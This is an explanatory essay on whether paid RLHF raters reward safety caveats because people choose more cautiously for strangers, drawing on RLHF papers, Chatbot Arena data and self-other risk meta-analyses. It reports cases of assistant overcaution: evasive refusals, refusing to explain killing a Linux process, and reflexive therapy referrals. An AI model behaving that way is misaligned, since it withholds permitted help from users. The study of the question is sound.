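# Deciding for others as an explanation of why hired AI raters favour caution

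## What is to be explained, and what is the proposed explanation?

Companies that build AI assistants pay people to compare the assistants' answers, and they use the comparisons to train the next version. A common complaint is that the resulting assistants warn too much. On one account, this happens because the paid raters reward warnings, disclaimers and referrals to professionals that users dislike. If so, the difference is a little odd, because raters are ordinary people who presumably use assistants themselves. Behavioural decision research, the experimental study of how people choose, offers one candidate explanation. A rater chooses an answer for a stranger and may have to justify the choice, while a user chooses for himself, and people may be more careful with a stranger's affairs than with their own. No published experiment seems to have tested this idea on AI raters, so anyone judging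 it has to rely on studies of other people making other choices, and on data about what raters and users prefer.

A man with a headache has drunk a glass of wine and asks an AI assistant whether he can take ibuprofen. The medical facts are fairly settled. The NHS's *How does ibuprofen work?* says that drinking alcohol while taking ibuprofen is usually safe, though too much alcohol may irritate the stomach. The Drugs.com page *Can you drink alcohol with ibuprofen?* gives much the same answer for a single glass, and adds that people with liver or kidney disease, high blood pressure or heart failure are most at risk.

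Suppose the assistant drafts a short answer and a long one. In both, it tells him that one glass is fine for most people and that heavy drinking could upset his stomach. In the long one, it also warns that mixing alcohol and medicines can be dangerous, and advises him to speak to a doctor before he takes the tablet.

The man knows that he had one glass and that his kidneys are fine. It is eleven at night and he isn't going to ring a doctor, so he prefers the short answer, since the long one would give him more to read and perhaps some needless worry. A rater sees the same question and answers, but she has never met him. He could be 25 and healthy, or 80 with heart failure. She prefers the long answer because someone else gets hurt if the short one goes wrong, and a reviewer might ask her why she passed over the safer-looking text. Some of this difference could arise from what each of them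 knows, even if both are equally willing to take risks. But the proposed explanation implies that the rater would lean towards the long answer even if she knew as much about the man as he does.

### How a rater's choice reaches the assistant

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, higher for answers that the contractors would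 probably prefer. OpenAI then adjusted GPT-3 so that its answers earned higher numbers.

Companies usually run this sequence more than once, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they keep updating the comparisons and the reward models. Some companies skip the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the two-stage method as standard but also points to Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, so both methods depend on them.

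The link between a rater's choice and a score is a simple formula, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for the early assistants of the AI company Anthropic. Let d be the score of the long ibuprofen answer minus the score of the short one. The predicted probability that a rater prefers the long answer is then

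P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If raters split evenly, d is zero. If 60 in 100 choose the long answer, d is about 0.41, and if 90 in 100 do, it is about 2.2.

Training pushes the assistant towards high scores, which can turn a mild preference among raters into a fixed habit. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for drifting from the starting model, multiplied by a weight λ. If training reached the best trade-off between score and penalty, it would multiply the starting odds of the long answer by e^(d/λ). If the assistant starts by giving the long answer half the time, raters prefer that answer 60–40, and λ = 0.1, the odds would go from even to about 58 to 1, and the warning would appear in 98 answers out of 100. This is only a sketch, because real training stops short of that optimum and scores depend on much besides warnings. However, Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001, which makes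 the penalty much weaker than in this example.

Nobody in this process consults the man with the headache. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts" and that the contractors' preferences reflected, among other things, their instructions and being paid for the work. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls this arrangement a proxy, since developers assume that what raters reward in a controlled setting mirrors what users want. He lists as an open question whether preferences expressed in a professional setting carry over to users.

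Hired raters are also no longer the only source of comparisons. Some products ask users which of two answers they prefer, or give them a thumbs-up button, though developers may use such data only to evaluate a model. AI models do a growing share of the judging. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison in 2026 at a dollar or more, and the price of one from an AI model at less than a cent. But he reports that much of the industry regards human data as a major technical advantage, so raters' habits remain worth understanding.

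### Caveats, hedges and refusals

People who complain about cautious assistants often lump together several kinds of text. A *safety caveat* is a warning, disclaimer or referral added to an answer, such as the advice to see a doctor in the long ibuprofen reply. An *uncertainty hedge* expresses doubt about whether a statement is true, as in "I think one glass is probably fine." A *refusal* withholds the answer, as in "I can't give medical advice." An assistant can add a caveat even when it is sure of its facts, and it can hedge about something harmless.

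When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately, then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had partly caused this by telling the contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning frankness about the limits of one's knowledge, from which the reward model learned to favour hedging. Contractors can follow that instruction without worrying about harm to anyone, so this example is weak evidence about warnings on medicines.

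At an earlier stage of their project at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure at all. They blamed training that had put too much emphasis on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, and noted that a bare "I can't answer that" would probably have scored very well on hostile prompts. To collect the harmlessness data, they had crowdworkers try to provoke the model and pick the *more harmful* of two replies at each turn. They then trained the reward model to score the other reply higher. The assistant could therefore learn to make referrals even if no crowdworker liked them.

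The explanation from deciding for others is mainly about caveats, not refusals. In 2023 some chat models would not explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, because they took the word literally. Lambert attributes such failures less to the training method than to the developers' guidelines for the data and to settings at deployment, and says they have become less prominent since. That decline doesn't settle the question about caveats, which are far easier for a developer to overlook. The man with the headache will notice at once if a model refuses to answer him, whereas a caveat takes him only a few seconds to read.

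### Risk, frames and choosing for someone else

Psychologists and economists often study caution with lotteries. For example, someone might choose between £45 for certain and a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing. The toss pays £50 on average, so a person who takes the £45 gives up £5 on average to avoid the uncertainty, which is called *risk aversion*. A person who would rather toss the coin than take a certain £55 is risk-seeking, and one who considers only the averages is risk-neutral. Economists commonly model risk aversion by assuming that each extra pound matters less than the one before. If the value of x pounds to someone is the square root of x, the toss has a value of ½ × √100 = 5, the same as a certain £25, so that person will prefer any certain sum above £25.

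Researchers extend the idea of risk well beyond money. In *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, a meta-analysis of many experiments, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) count any decision under uncertainty as a risky choice if at least one option has a risky outcome. Their definition includes asking someone out on a date, and it does not require risk to involve harm.

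The description of a choice matters too. If the same person is given £100 and must then either give back £50 or toss a coin to decide whether he loses all of it or none, he ends up with a sure £50 or an even chance of £100. The outcomes would be the same if he had chosen between winning a sure £50 and tossing a coin for £100. Yet people tend to avoid risk when they see the options as gains (a *gain frame*) and to seek it when they see them as losses (a *loss frame*). A rater told to look out for harm probably reads the ibuprofen question as one about losses, while the man with the headache is thinking about relief.

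To study choices made for other people, experimenters have participants choose money or a treatment for a recipient who has no say. The *self-other difference* is the gap between what participants choose for the recipient and what they, or similar participants, choose for themselves. Someone who would toss the coin for himself but takes the sure £45 for a stranger shows a *cautious shift*. Across 49 studies, Batteux and colleagues found no overall self-other difference, although they did find differences in particular domains and frames.

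*Accountability* is different from deciding for others. A person is accountable when he expects to have to justify a choice, or expects someone to reward or punish him for it. Doctors who fear lawsuits and choose conservative treatments for their patients are both deciding for others and accountable, so their example cannot show which of the two makes them careful. Batteux and colleagues report an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann that separated the two. Participants took *more* risk with another person's money than with their own, and the difference disappeared when the experimenters made them accountable.

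### The four premises

With these concepts in place, the explanation comes down to four premises.

1. Raters favour safety caveats more than end users do.
2. People choose more cautiously when they choose for someone else, or when they are accountable for the choice.
3. Preferring the answer with the caveat is a cautious choice in that sense.
4. A rater's working situation triggers the effect.

The explanation needs all four premises. Premise 1 is an empirical claim and may hold only for some kinds of question. Without it, there is no gap to explain. Without premise 2, the gap has no cause. The other two premises are easier to take for granted, but the explanation depends on them just as much.

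Premise 3 treats the choice between two texts as a choice between two lotteries. The comparison partly fits, because the long ibuprofen answer resembles insurance: the man accepts a small but certain loss of time and some annoyance in return for a lower chance of an improbable but serious harm. But someone who picks the sure £45 for a stranger decides what the stranger gets. The rater doesn't decide what happens to the user, who can read the warning and still take the tablet. Her choice is closer to choosing advice, and Batteux and colleagues excluded advice and ratings from their analysis, counting only actual choices on a recipient's behalf. It is also unclear whose risk she is reducing. If she picks the long answer so that no reviewer can fault her, she is protecting herself more than the user.

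Premise 4 is about the job itself. Even if people do become careful when deciding for a stranger, a rater on her two-hundredth comparison of the day may not feel that she is deciding for anyone, and the instructions can both encourage and discourage caution. For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness on most tasks. They allowed an exception for answers that were much more helpful and only slightly less safe, but not in high-stakes domains such as medical advice. For borderline cases, they asked the contractors which answer they would rather receive themselves, which invites a rater to choose as a user would. They had also told the contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data.

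Premise 2 gives two possible causes of caution, choosing for someone else and being accountable for the choice, and some kinds of rating work separate them. The contractors for InstructGPT mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, and they had got the job partly by ranking answers much as the researchers did, so both causes could have affected them. The crowdworkers of Bai and colleagues wrote their own messages to the assistant and chose between the replies. They were choosing for someone else only in a weak sense, but they had some accountability, since they were paid and the researchers spot-checked their writing and banned a few people for very poor data. A volunteer who compares answers to strangers' questions, with nobody checking the results, would be choosing for others without being accountable. If accountability alone produces the caution, this volunteer should like the short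 ibuprofen answer about as much as the man with the headache does. If choosing for someone else is enough, the volunteer should lean towards the long one.

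## Do hired raters reward caveats that users reject?

Premise 1 is a claim about both hired raters and users, and researchers have studied the two groups in different ways. The evidence about raters comes mainly from the assistants and reward models trained on their choices, while the evidence about users comes from votes, surveys and logs of conversations that people continued or abandoned. Most of this work is about refusals and covers caveats only in passing.

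### What raters have rewarded

Much of the case against raters goes back to Anthropic in 2022. The company's early assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) traced this to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

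They attributed this to the instructions. They had "simply asked workers to choose the more harmless response", which they thought had likely produced a good deal of data favouring evasion. If someone asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the reply "I can't answer that" can't hurt anybody, so a rater told to pick the more harmless reply will pick it. A rater who cared nothing about the neighbour or the person asking would also pick it if she followed the instruction. So the raters may have chosen cautious replies without feeling cautious themselves.

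There is some doubt even about the instruction. Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and collected the harmlessness data by having them choose the worse reply. The conversations therefore tended to get worse as they went on, and Bai and colleagues conceded that such data was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. The reward model would have been trained on many pairs of a bad reply and a worse one, and few in which a thoughtful answer beat a canned one. *Constitutional AI* acknowledges in a footnote that this, too, may have caused the evasiveness.

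For the tests in the new paper, the researchers changed the rule and told crowdworkers to prefer the more nuanced, transparent and thoughtful reply to the more evasive one when both were about equally harmless. The researchers used these choices to calculate Elo ratings, in which a wider gap between two assistants means that raters prefer the higher-rated one more often. Under the new rule, the harmlessness rating of an assistant trained on the old data fell during the later stages of its training. Its lead over an assistant trained only to be helpful was also much smaller than in the earlier paper. Bai and colleagues suspected that the assistant had kept getting more evasive and that raters were now marking it down for this.

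If they were right, one sentence of instructions was enough to change what raters appeared to want. But some of the change may have come from the raters themselves, not the rule. The company had found most of its earlier crowdworkers through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and it got the new ones through Surge AI. The researchers also applied the rule only in these tests and kept the old training data, so they couldn't tell whether training on ratings made under the new rule would have produced a less evasive assistant.

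Raters, however, seem to prefer plain answers to ones that express uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" Plain statements scored 4.03 on average. Replies that expressed certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", scored 0.82, and replies that hedged, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", scored −1.86. Under the formula that links scores to choices, the gap of 5.89 would mean that raters pick the plain reply over the hedged one about 997 times in 1,000.

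The raters' bias against hedges was much weaker than the reward model's. When Zhou and colleagues searched the comparisons used to train the reward model, they found hedges in 4.47% of winning texts and 5.02% of losing ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won about 9% less often than plain ones, which is close to an even split. Raters also slightly disfavoured marks of certainty, which appeared in 2.72% of winning texts and 2.95% of losing ones. They seem to have mildly preferred text that doesn't comment on its own reliability. The reward model's stronger bias against hedges may have arisen because training magnifies small preferences, or it may be specific to questions about capital cities, where a hedge tells the reader little except that the assistant doesn't know.

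The two findings are compatible. One of the datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched was Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so both tendencies could have come partly from the same people. A rater choosing the better answer might mark down "I think it's Nouakchott" because the hedge makes a harmless answer look less competent. When asked which reply is less harmful, she might reward "I can't help with that" because it contains no harmful information.

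Neither finding has much bearing on the warning in the ibuprofen answer, which comes with a full reply to a sincere medical question. But the work on hedges is evidence against the broader idea that raters like every kind of caution. A person who worried about a stranger would presumably want him to know when an answer might be wrong, and people do act on such signals. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 online participants whether they would rely on an assistant's answers to trivia questions or look them up. The participants relied on about nine in ten plain answers and chose to look up about nine in ten hedged ones. A second group of 25 used an assistant that hedged exactly when it was wrong, and they made the right decision 97% of the time. If anything, the raters slightly marked down a kind of warning that could have helped users.

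### What users reject

The largest body of data on users comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two models and votes for one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that the site is free, requires no registration and does not pay its users. The voters therefore have no employer to please, and they judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves.

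Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a language model on them to label the rest. His scheme separates *ethical refusals*, where a model declines on grounds such as safety or the law, from *ethical disclaimers*, where it raises such a concern but still attempts the task. In one of his examples, a user asks for a formula for recovering gambling losses, and the model supplies some formulas after a rather preachy safety caveat that it does not encourage betting.

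Users plainly disliked the refusals. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, against 36% for plain answers, and when a refusal met a plain answer it won only 4% of the time. (About three comparisons in ten ended in a tie, so an evenly matched answer would win roughly 35%.)

The disclaimers did much better. They won 38% of their comparisons, slightly more than plain answers did, but that figure is inflated because some of their opponents were refusals. Against plain answers, they won 27%. If ties were as common in these contests as elsewhere, about 60% of the users who took a side preferred the plain answer. Pasch also ran a regression to estimate the effect of disclaimers and refusals while holding constant the models involved, the length of the answers and their similarity to the prompt. An ethical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by 7 percentage points, and an ethical refusal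 by 37.

So users appear to dislike caveats, but only mildly, and in more than a quarter of the contests they voted for the caveated answer over the plain one. Even the 7-point drop may not apply to the man with the headache. The regression in effect compares answers of equal length, so an answer with a disclaimer has less room for everything else, whereas his long answer contains everything in the short one and adds a warning. Arena voters also tended to favour longer answers. An increase in length of one standard deviation went with a gain of about 8 points, roughly the size of the drop that went with a disclaimer, so the average voter may not resent the extra reading as he does.

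The estimate for disclaimers needs particular caution. Only 2.9% of Pasch's hand-labelled answers, or about a hundred, were ethical disclaimers, and the classifier learned the category from fewer than that because he set some aside for testing. It was right 88% of the time across all categories, but it could have been much less accurate on such a rare one. The true penalty is smaller than 7 points if the classifier mistook some refusals for disclaimers, and probably larger if it mistook some plain answers for them. The voters were also self-selected, and some may have come to test models and had no use for the answer. They saw the two answers side by side, which makes a warning in one of them more conspicuous than it would be in a single reply.

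Votes show which answer people prefer but not whether they care enough to leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether refusals make users leave, using LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large public collections of real conversations with AI models. People who type risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does, so a simple comparison of users who met a refusal with users who didn't would be misleading. Kireyev instead used the randomness in the models themselves, since a model that receives the same prompt twice may refuse once and comply once. For example, two users sent Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent gangster's speech. The model refused one user, who left, and wrote the speech for the other, who carried on. Across thousands of conversations, Kireyev adjusted for the content and riskiness of the prompt and estimated how much a refusal changed the chance that the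 user would send another message.

He had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 combinations of model and conversation pool. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, he found no distinguishable effect. The adjustment changed the results for some models a great deal. For Koala-13b, it shrank a raw difference of 21 points to 3, which could easily be chance. The effect also varied with the users. For the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal reduced the share who continued by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and 2.9 points in a sample weighted towards risky prompts.

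However, leaving is an imperfect measure of displeasure, because satisfied users may have nothing more to ask and annoyed ones may stay to try again. Refusals seemed to *increase* further messages in only one case, involving GPT-3.5-turbo, and there 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the original request. The method also assumes that nothing about the prompt beyond its measured content and riskiness influenced both the refusal and the user's next step. Kireyev tested how strong such an influence would have to be to overturn his results, and some estimates are more robust than others. He also warns that both collections come from sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. He measured only refusals, but notes that the same approach would work for hedging.

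Users who dislike refusals can also switch to another model. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, modelled users' choices on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky prompts. If users switch for this reason, a cautious assistant's logs will underrepresent the people its caution annoys most.

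### People and reward models on the same replies

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, came closer to comparing the two sides, because they tested the same types of reply on people and on reward models. They recruited 480 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and each person judged eight replies. Every prompt looked neutral, such as a request for some classic jokes, but came with a motive for the participant to adopt. In the harmless version, the participant was a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, and in the malicious version he wanted jokes to use against certain groups. The participant then saw a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it on several 7-point scales, including helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

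The replies came in five types: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of a safer topic, full compliance, and what Zheng and colleagues call *partial compliance*. People liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Partial compliance came next, and it lowered ratings on the favourable scales by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

Partial compliance is deliberately vague and doesn't disclose that anything is being withheld, so users' preference for it over a flat refusal doesn't show that they accept cautious answers in general. The man with the headache might get a pleasant paragraph about how alcohol and painkillers can interact, with no word on whether he can take the tablet. A caveated answer would tell him that he can and then add a warning. People who prefer vagueness to a flat refusal may or may not find that warning tiresome.

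Zheng and colleagues then had five reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, score the same types of reply. Partial compliance often scored lowest of the four types that withhold something, and several models scored flat refusals highest of all when the motive was malicious. The researchers conclude that training pushes assistants away from the replies people prefer. But on a second set of prompts, which looked harmful on the surface, two of the reward models gave full compliance the top score whatever the motive.

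This is the most recent evidence here on raters, and it is indirect. Developers may train a reward model partly on comparisons by other AI models, in which case its scores aren't a record of human taste. A low score for a vague answer could also reflect an ordinary dislike of vagueness rather than a fondness for caution. The people in the study earned about 12 dollars an hour to play assigned roles and react to prompts someone else had written, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in character. In those respects they resembled hired raters more than the man who wants to know about his tablet.

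### How much of a gap is there?

The raters behind Anthropic's evasive assistant and the users behind the 8% win rate for refusals in Pasch's data judged very different prompts, so the contrast doesn't show that the two groups want opposite things. The crowdworkers had written their prompts as provocations, whereas 70% of the ethical refusals in the Arena data followed prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Users were a little more forgiving when the tool did flag the prompt. Refusals then won 11% of comparisons instead of 7%, and 15 to 17% when the prompt involved hate speech or illegal activity. Hired raters might be just as irritated as users by a refusal to tell a joke, so some of the apparent disagreement over refusals could disappear if both groups judged the same prompts.

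Users and raters may not disagree about uncertainty hedges. Pasch had a separate category for answers in which the model admits a limitation and then does its best, such as saying it can't be sure of Real Madrid's line-up before suggesting one. These answers lost about 10 points with users in his regression, and raters also leaned slightly against them.

The available evidence on caveats covers users but not hired raters. None of these studies showed the same caveated answers to hired raters and to the people who asked the questions, and none from 2023 onwards measured how hired raters respond to a warning attached to a full answer. Such data may exist elsewhere, perhaps inside the companies that pay for the ratings. Premise 1 therefore combines a modest finding about users with a guess about raters. The guess has some support from how raters treated evasive replies in 2022 under one set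 of instructions.

The premise could hold in a weak form even if raters have no preference for caveats. Suppose that users prefer the plain answer 60–40 and that raters split evenly. A reward model trained on the users' votes would penalise the warning, while one trained on the raters' choices would neither penalise nor reward it, so an assistant trained with the second model would warn more often than one trained with the first. But indifferent raters would only leave in place the warnings the assistant already gave. The original complaint depends on the assistant learning to give *more* warnings from the comparisons, which would require raters to favour the caveat. There is no direct evidence that they do.

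The complaint may also be going out of date, at least for one kind of caveat. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports that researchers put 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to models released from 2022 to 2025 by OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers. Only about 1% of the outputs from 2025 carried a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* describes a significant decline since 2022 in what appears to be the same study, led by Roxana Daneshjou at Stanford. These disclaimers would probably not have declined so much if raters had kept rewarding them and nothing had opposed that. Developers may have changed the instructions or overruled the raters, or the raters may never have liked disclaimers that much. However, the researchers did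 not count simple advice to consult a doctor, so the warning in the long ibuprofen answer could be as common as ever.

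## Are people more cautious for others than for themselves?

Researchers can test premise 2 without AI raters. Since the 1960s, they have compared people's choices for themselves with their choices for others, and three meta-analyses have combined the results. (A meta-analysis averages the findings of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones.) All three found a small average difference or none, and they don't seem to agree on its direction. But averaging over bets, romances and operations can hide differences between them, and people do seem to be more cautious for others in medical decisions.

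### A typical experiment

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney describe a fairly typical experiment in *Do we become more cautious for others*. They recruited 120 people in Britain and offered them choices between a sure sum and a gamble worth the same on average, such as £20 for certain or a 40% chance of £50. Each participant made 16 choices about winning money and 16 about losing it. They made the whole set once for themselves and once for a stranger, whom they were asked to imagine as another participant. Half the participants saw sums 10,000 times as large. Nobody won or lost real money.

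Participants took the gamble 29% of the time for themselves and 34% of the time for the stranger, so they were less cautious for the stranger. The difference came from choices about gains; over losses, they treated the stranger much as they treated themselves. The researchers then ran a second version with 276 people, smaller sums and a real bonus of up to £15. Participants again took more risk for the other person over gains but not over losses. In this version, they took more risk with the other person's money when the sums went up to £50, but not when they stopped at £10, so higher stakes did not make them more careful with a stranger's money.

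Both versions use a *within-subjects* design, in which the same people choose for themselves and for someone else. This design needs fewer participants because each serves as their own comparison, but they can easily guess what the researchers are comparing and may exaggerate the difference or try to look consistent. In a *between-subjects* design, one group chooses for itself and another chooses for someone else, which is closer to the situation of AI raters and users. In their meta-analysis, Batteux and colleagues found no overall difference between the results of the two designs, although in the medical studies the cautious shift was somewhat larger when the same people made both choices.

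Experimenters use different tasks, so they need a common scale to compare results. The usual one is the effect size d:

d = (average for others − average for oneself) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another. Judging by the published confidence intervals, it was about 20 percentage points in the first experiment. Dividing the gap of just under 5 points by that figure gives a d of a little over 0.2. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some papers report g, which is d corrected for small samples and can be read the same way.

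### Three averages

Pavel Atanasov's meta-analysis, the earliest of the three, covers 28 effects from 18 studies with 4,784 participants. On average, people were more cautious for others than for themselves (d = 0.15). The difference was larger where losses were possible (d = 0.33). Where participants could only gain, they were less cautious for others (d = −0.06), but that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. These figures come from the paper's abstract, as reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*.

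The effect may be smaller than 0.15 for a rater and a user who will never meet. Atanasov found an effect of 0.33 when the chooser and the recipient had a reciprocal relationship. Without one, the effect was 0.11, and he could not rule out zero. The difference could be due to chance, so the abstract is only weak evidence that people show less of this caution when choosing for strangers.

Batteux and colleagues use the opposite sign, so a positive number means more risk for others. Their average over 49 studies and 7,576 participants was g = 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.092 to 0.109. An average cautious shift of 0.15 (−0.15 on their scale) would lie outside that range. But results varied across the three domains they examined. People took less risk for others in medical decisions (−0.297), more in decisions about personal relationships (0.571), and about the same in decisions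 about money (0.036).

Converting the medical figure into choices makes it easier to judge. A common formula links an effect size to an odds ratio:

ln(odds ratio) = d × π/√3.

With d = 0.297, the right-hand side is about 0.54, so the odds ratio is e^0.54, or about 1.71. If half of people take the cautious option for themselves, about 63% would take it for someone else, because the odds rise from 1:1 to 1.71:1. The increase is smaller if most people are already cautious, for example from 90% to about 94%.

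Thirteen people in a hundred is not many, but in the earlier sketch of training, a split of 60 to 40 put a warning into almost every answer, and 63 to 37 is slightly wider. If the medical effect were as strong in raters, it could matter a good deal to the finished assistant.

The main difficulty with the third meta-analysis is working out the direction of its average effect. Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, asked whether people make riskier choices for others, and noted that earlier results were mixed. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, gives their average as d = 0.10 but doesn't say whether that means more or less risk for others. It probably means slightly more. Mayiwar also cites values between −0.66 and −0.78 from the same analysis for hypothetical scenarios with high stakes,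 and Batteux and colleagues, in their paper on large sums, cite the analysis for the finding that people accept less risk for others in medicine. If the high-stakes scenarios show the same caution as the medical ones, negative values indicate caution, so the positive average indicates slightly more risk for others.

The last column below applies the conversion to each result, assuming that half of people would take the cautious option for themselves.

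| Meta-analysis and group of studies | Effect size | Meaning of a positive number | Cautious choices for someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasov, all | 0.15 | more caution for others | 57% |
| Atanasov, losses possible | 0.33 | more caution for others | 65% |
| Batteux and colleagues, all | 0.009 | more risk for others | 50% |
| Batteux and colleagues, medical | −0.297 | more risk for others | 63% |
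| Batteux and colleagues, personal relationships | 0.571 | more risk for others | 26% |
| Batteux and colleagues, money | 0.036 | more risk for others | 48% |
| Batteux and colleagues, loss frame | −0.264 | more risk for others | 62% |
| Polman and Wu, all | 0.10 | probably more risk for others | 45% |

### Why the averages disagree

Part of the answer is that Atanasov's analysis covered only studies from before 2012, as Batteux and colleagues note. They did their own main search in 2017 and added some later work. Many of the paid experiments involving money came out in between. A review of such experiments in Demnitz's *Risky Choices on Behalf of Others* (2020) lists nine papers, six of them from 2012 or later.

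The overall average also depends on the mix of domains, so two researchers could agree about how people behave in every domain and still report different averages. Batteux and colleagues included 31 studies of money, 11 of medical decisions and 8 of relationships. A simple average of the three domain results, weighted by the number of studies, is about 0.05 towards risk. Without the relationship studies, it is about 0.05 towards caution. With equal numbers of medical and money studies and none on relationships, it would be 0.13 towards caution, which is close to Atanasov's figure.

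So the average of 0.009 is weak evidence against premise 2 for medical questions, but better evidence against the general claim that people become more careful whenever they choose for someone else. The relationship studies are the clearest counterexample, since participants were more willing to take risks such as starting a relationship, or taking one further, for a friend than for themselves. If raters behaved the same way, they would prefer bolder answers to questions about love than the people asking would.

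However, all eight relationship studies used or adapted scenarios from a single 2003 paper by Beisswanger and colleagues, so their agreement may partly reflect those scenarios. Different ones, such as whether to report a colleague or lend money to a cousin, might show a smaller effect or even more caution for others.

### Money and losses

The money experiments average 0.036, but their results differ considerably. Demnitz compares two that used similar methods. In both, separate groups chose between a safe and a risky option for themselves or for others, and the researchers paid out one of the gambles. Polman found less caution for others in bets that could win or lose money, while Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider found no difference.

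Other work is just as mixed. *Risk taking on behalf of others* (Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga, 2020) found a slight tendency to take less risk with other people's money, although the averages on one gamble did not differ significantly. The brain-imaging study *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others* found people more willing to risk financial harm to others than to themselves.

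Batteux and colleagues' meta-analysis measured this disagreement with a statistic called Q, which would be around 30 for 31 studies that differed only by chance. For the money studies it was oddly low, at 11.4, so the results varied less than chance alone would normally make them. One possible reason is that the calculation overstated each study's uncertainty. If so, the analysis could have missed real differences between experiments.

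Extra caution for others seems more likely when a choice involves losses, which are probably what a rater has in mind. Batteux and colleagues found a cautious shift of 0.264 when a choice was framed purely as a loss, and 0.300 when it was framed as a loss with some chance of a gain. But all 12 pure-loss results came from money studies, and all seven results with a chance of a gain came from medical studies, so the second figure partly repeats the medical finding and is not separate evidence about losses. They found no difference between choosing for others and for oneself in investments and other bets that started from a possible gain but could also lose money.

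Individual experiments contradict the pattern too. *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2014) reports a large paid experiment with a random sample of the Danish population. Participants chose the same for others as for themselves when losses were impossible, but took more risk for others when losses were possible. *Self other differences in decision making under risk* (Lu, Shang and Li, 2018) reports two studies that found extra caution for others over gains and no difference over losses, roughly the reverse of what Batteux and colleagues found.

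One of Demnitz's own experiments is closer to the choice about a safety caveat. Participants read weather forecasts and decided whether to salt the roads, trying to lose as little as possible from a virtual budget. Salting is a precaution with a small, certain downside, much like the warning in the long ibuprofen answer. Participants who decided for a stranger were less cautious than those who decided for themselves. In a companion experiment on choosing crops, Demnitz also found no support for extra caution when people decided for others.

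Most gambling experiments tell participants the exact odds, which raters are never given. People may behave differently when they have to learn the odds by trying the options. Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig (2019), in *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, ran two preregistered experiments of this kind. On average, participants were more cautious for others, but only when the risky option was worth more than the safe one, so their caution tended to cost the recipient money.

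Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, also found that participants were more cautious for others than for themselves when choosing between possible gains, if they had learned from experience. The difference disappeared when they could read a description of the odds. A rater fits neither case very well, because she doesn't know how likely the man with the headache is to come to harm and hasn't watched many other people take the tablet.

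### The medical finding

The medical result is the most useful one in the table for the ibuprofen question, but the estimate of −0.297 is uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.481 to −0.112. By the same conversion, if half of people took the cautious option for themselves, between 55% and 71% would take it for someone else. Batteux and colleagues also tried correcting for studies that might be missing because they were never published. The correction adds imaginary studies until the spread of results looks balanced, and it reduced the effect to −0.194, which means about 59% would take the cautious option for someone else. A second test gave no sign that studies were missing, so the correction may have been unnecessary.

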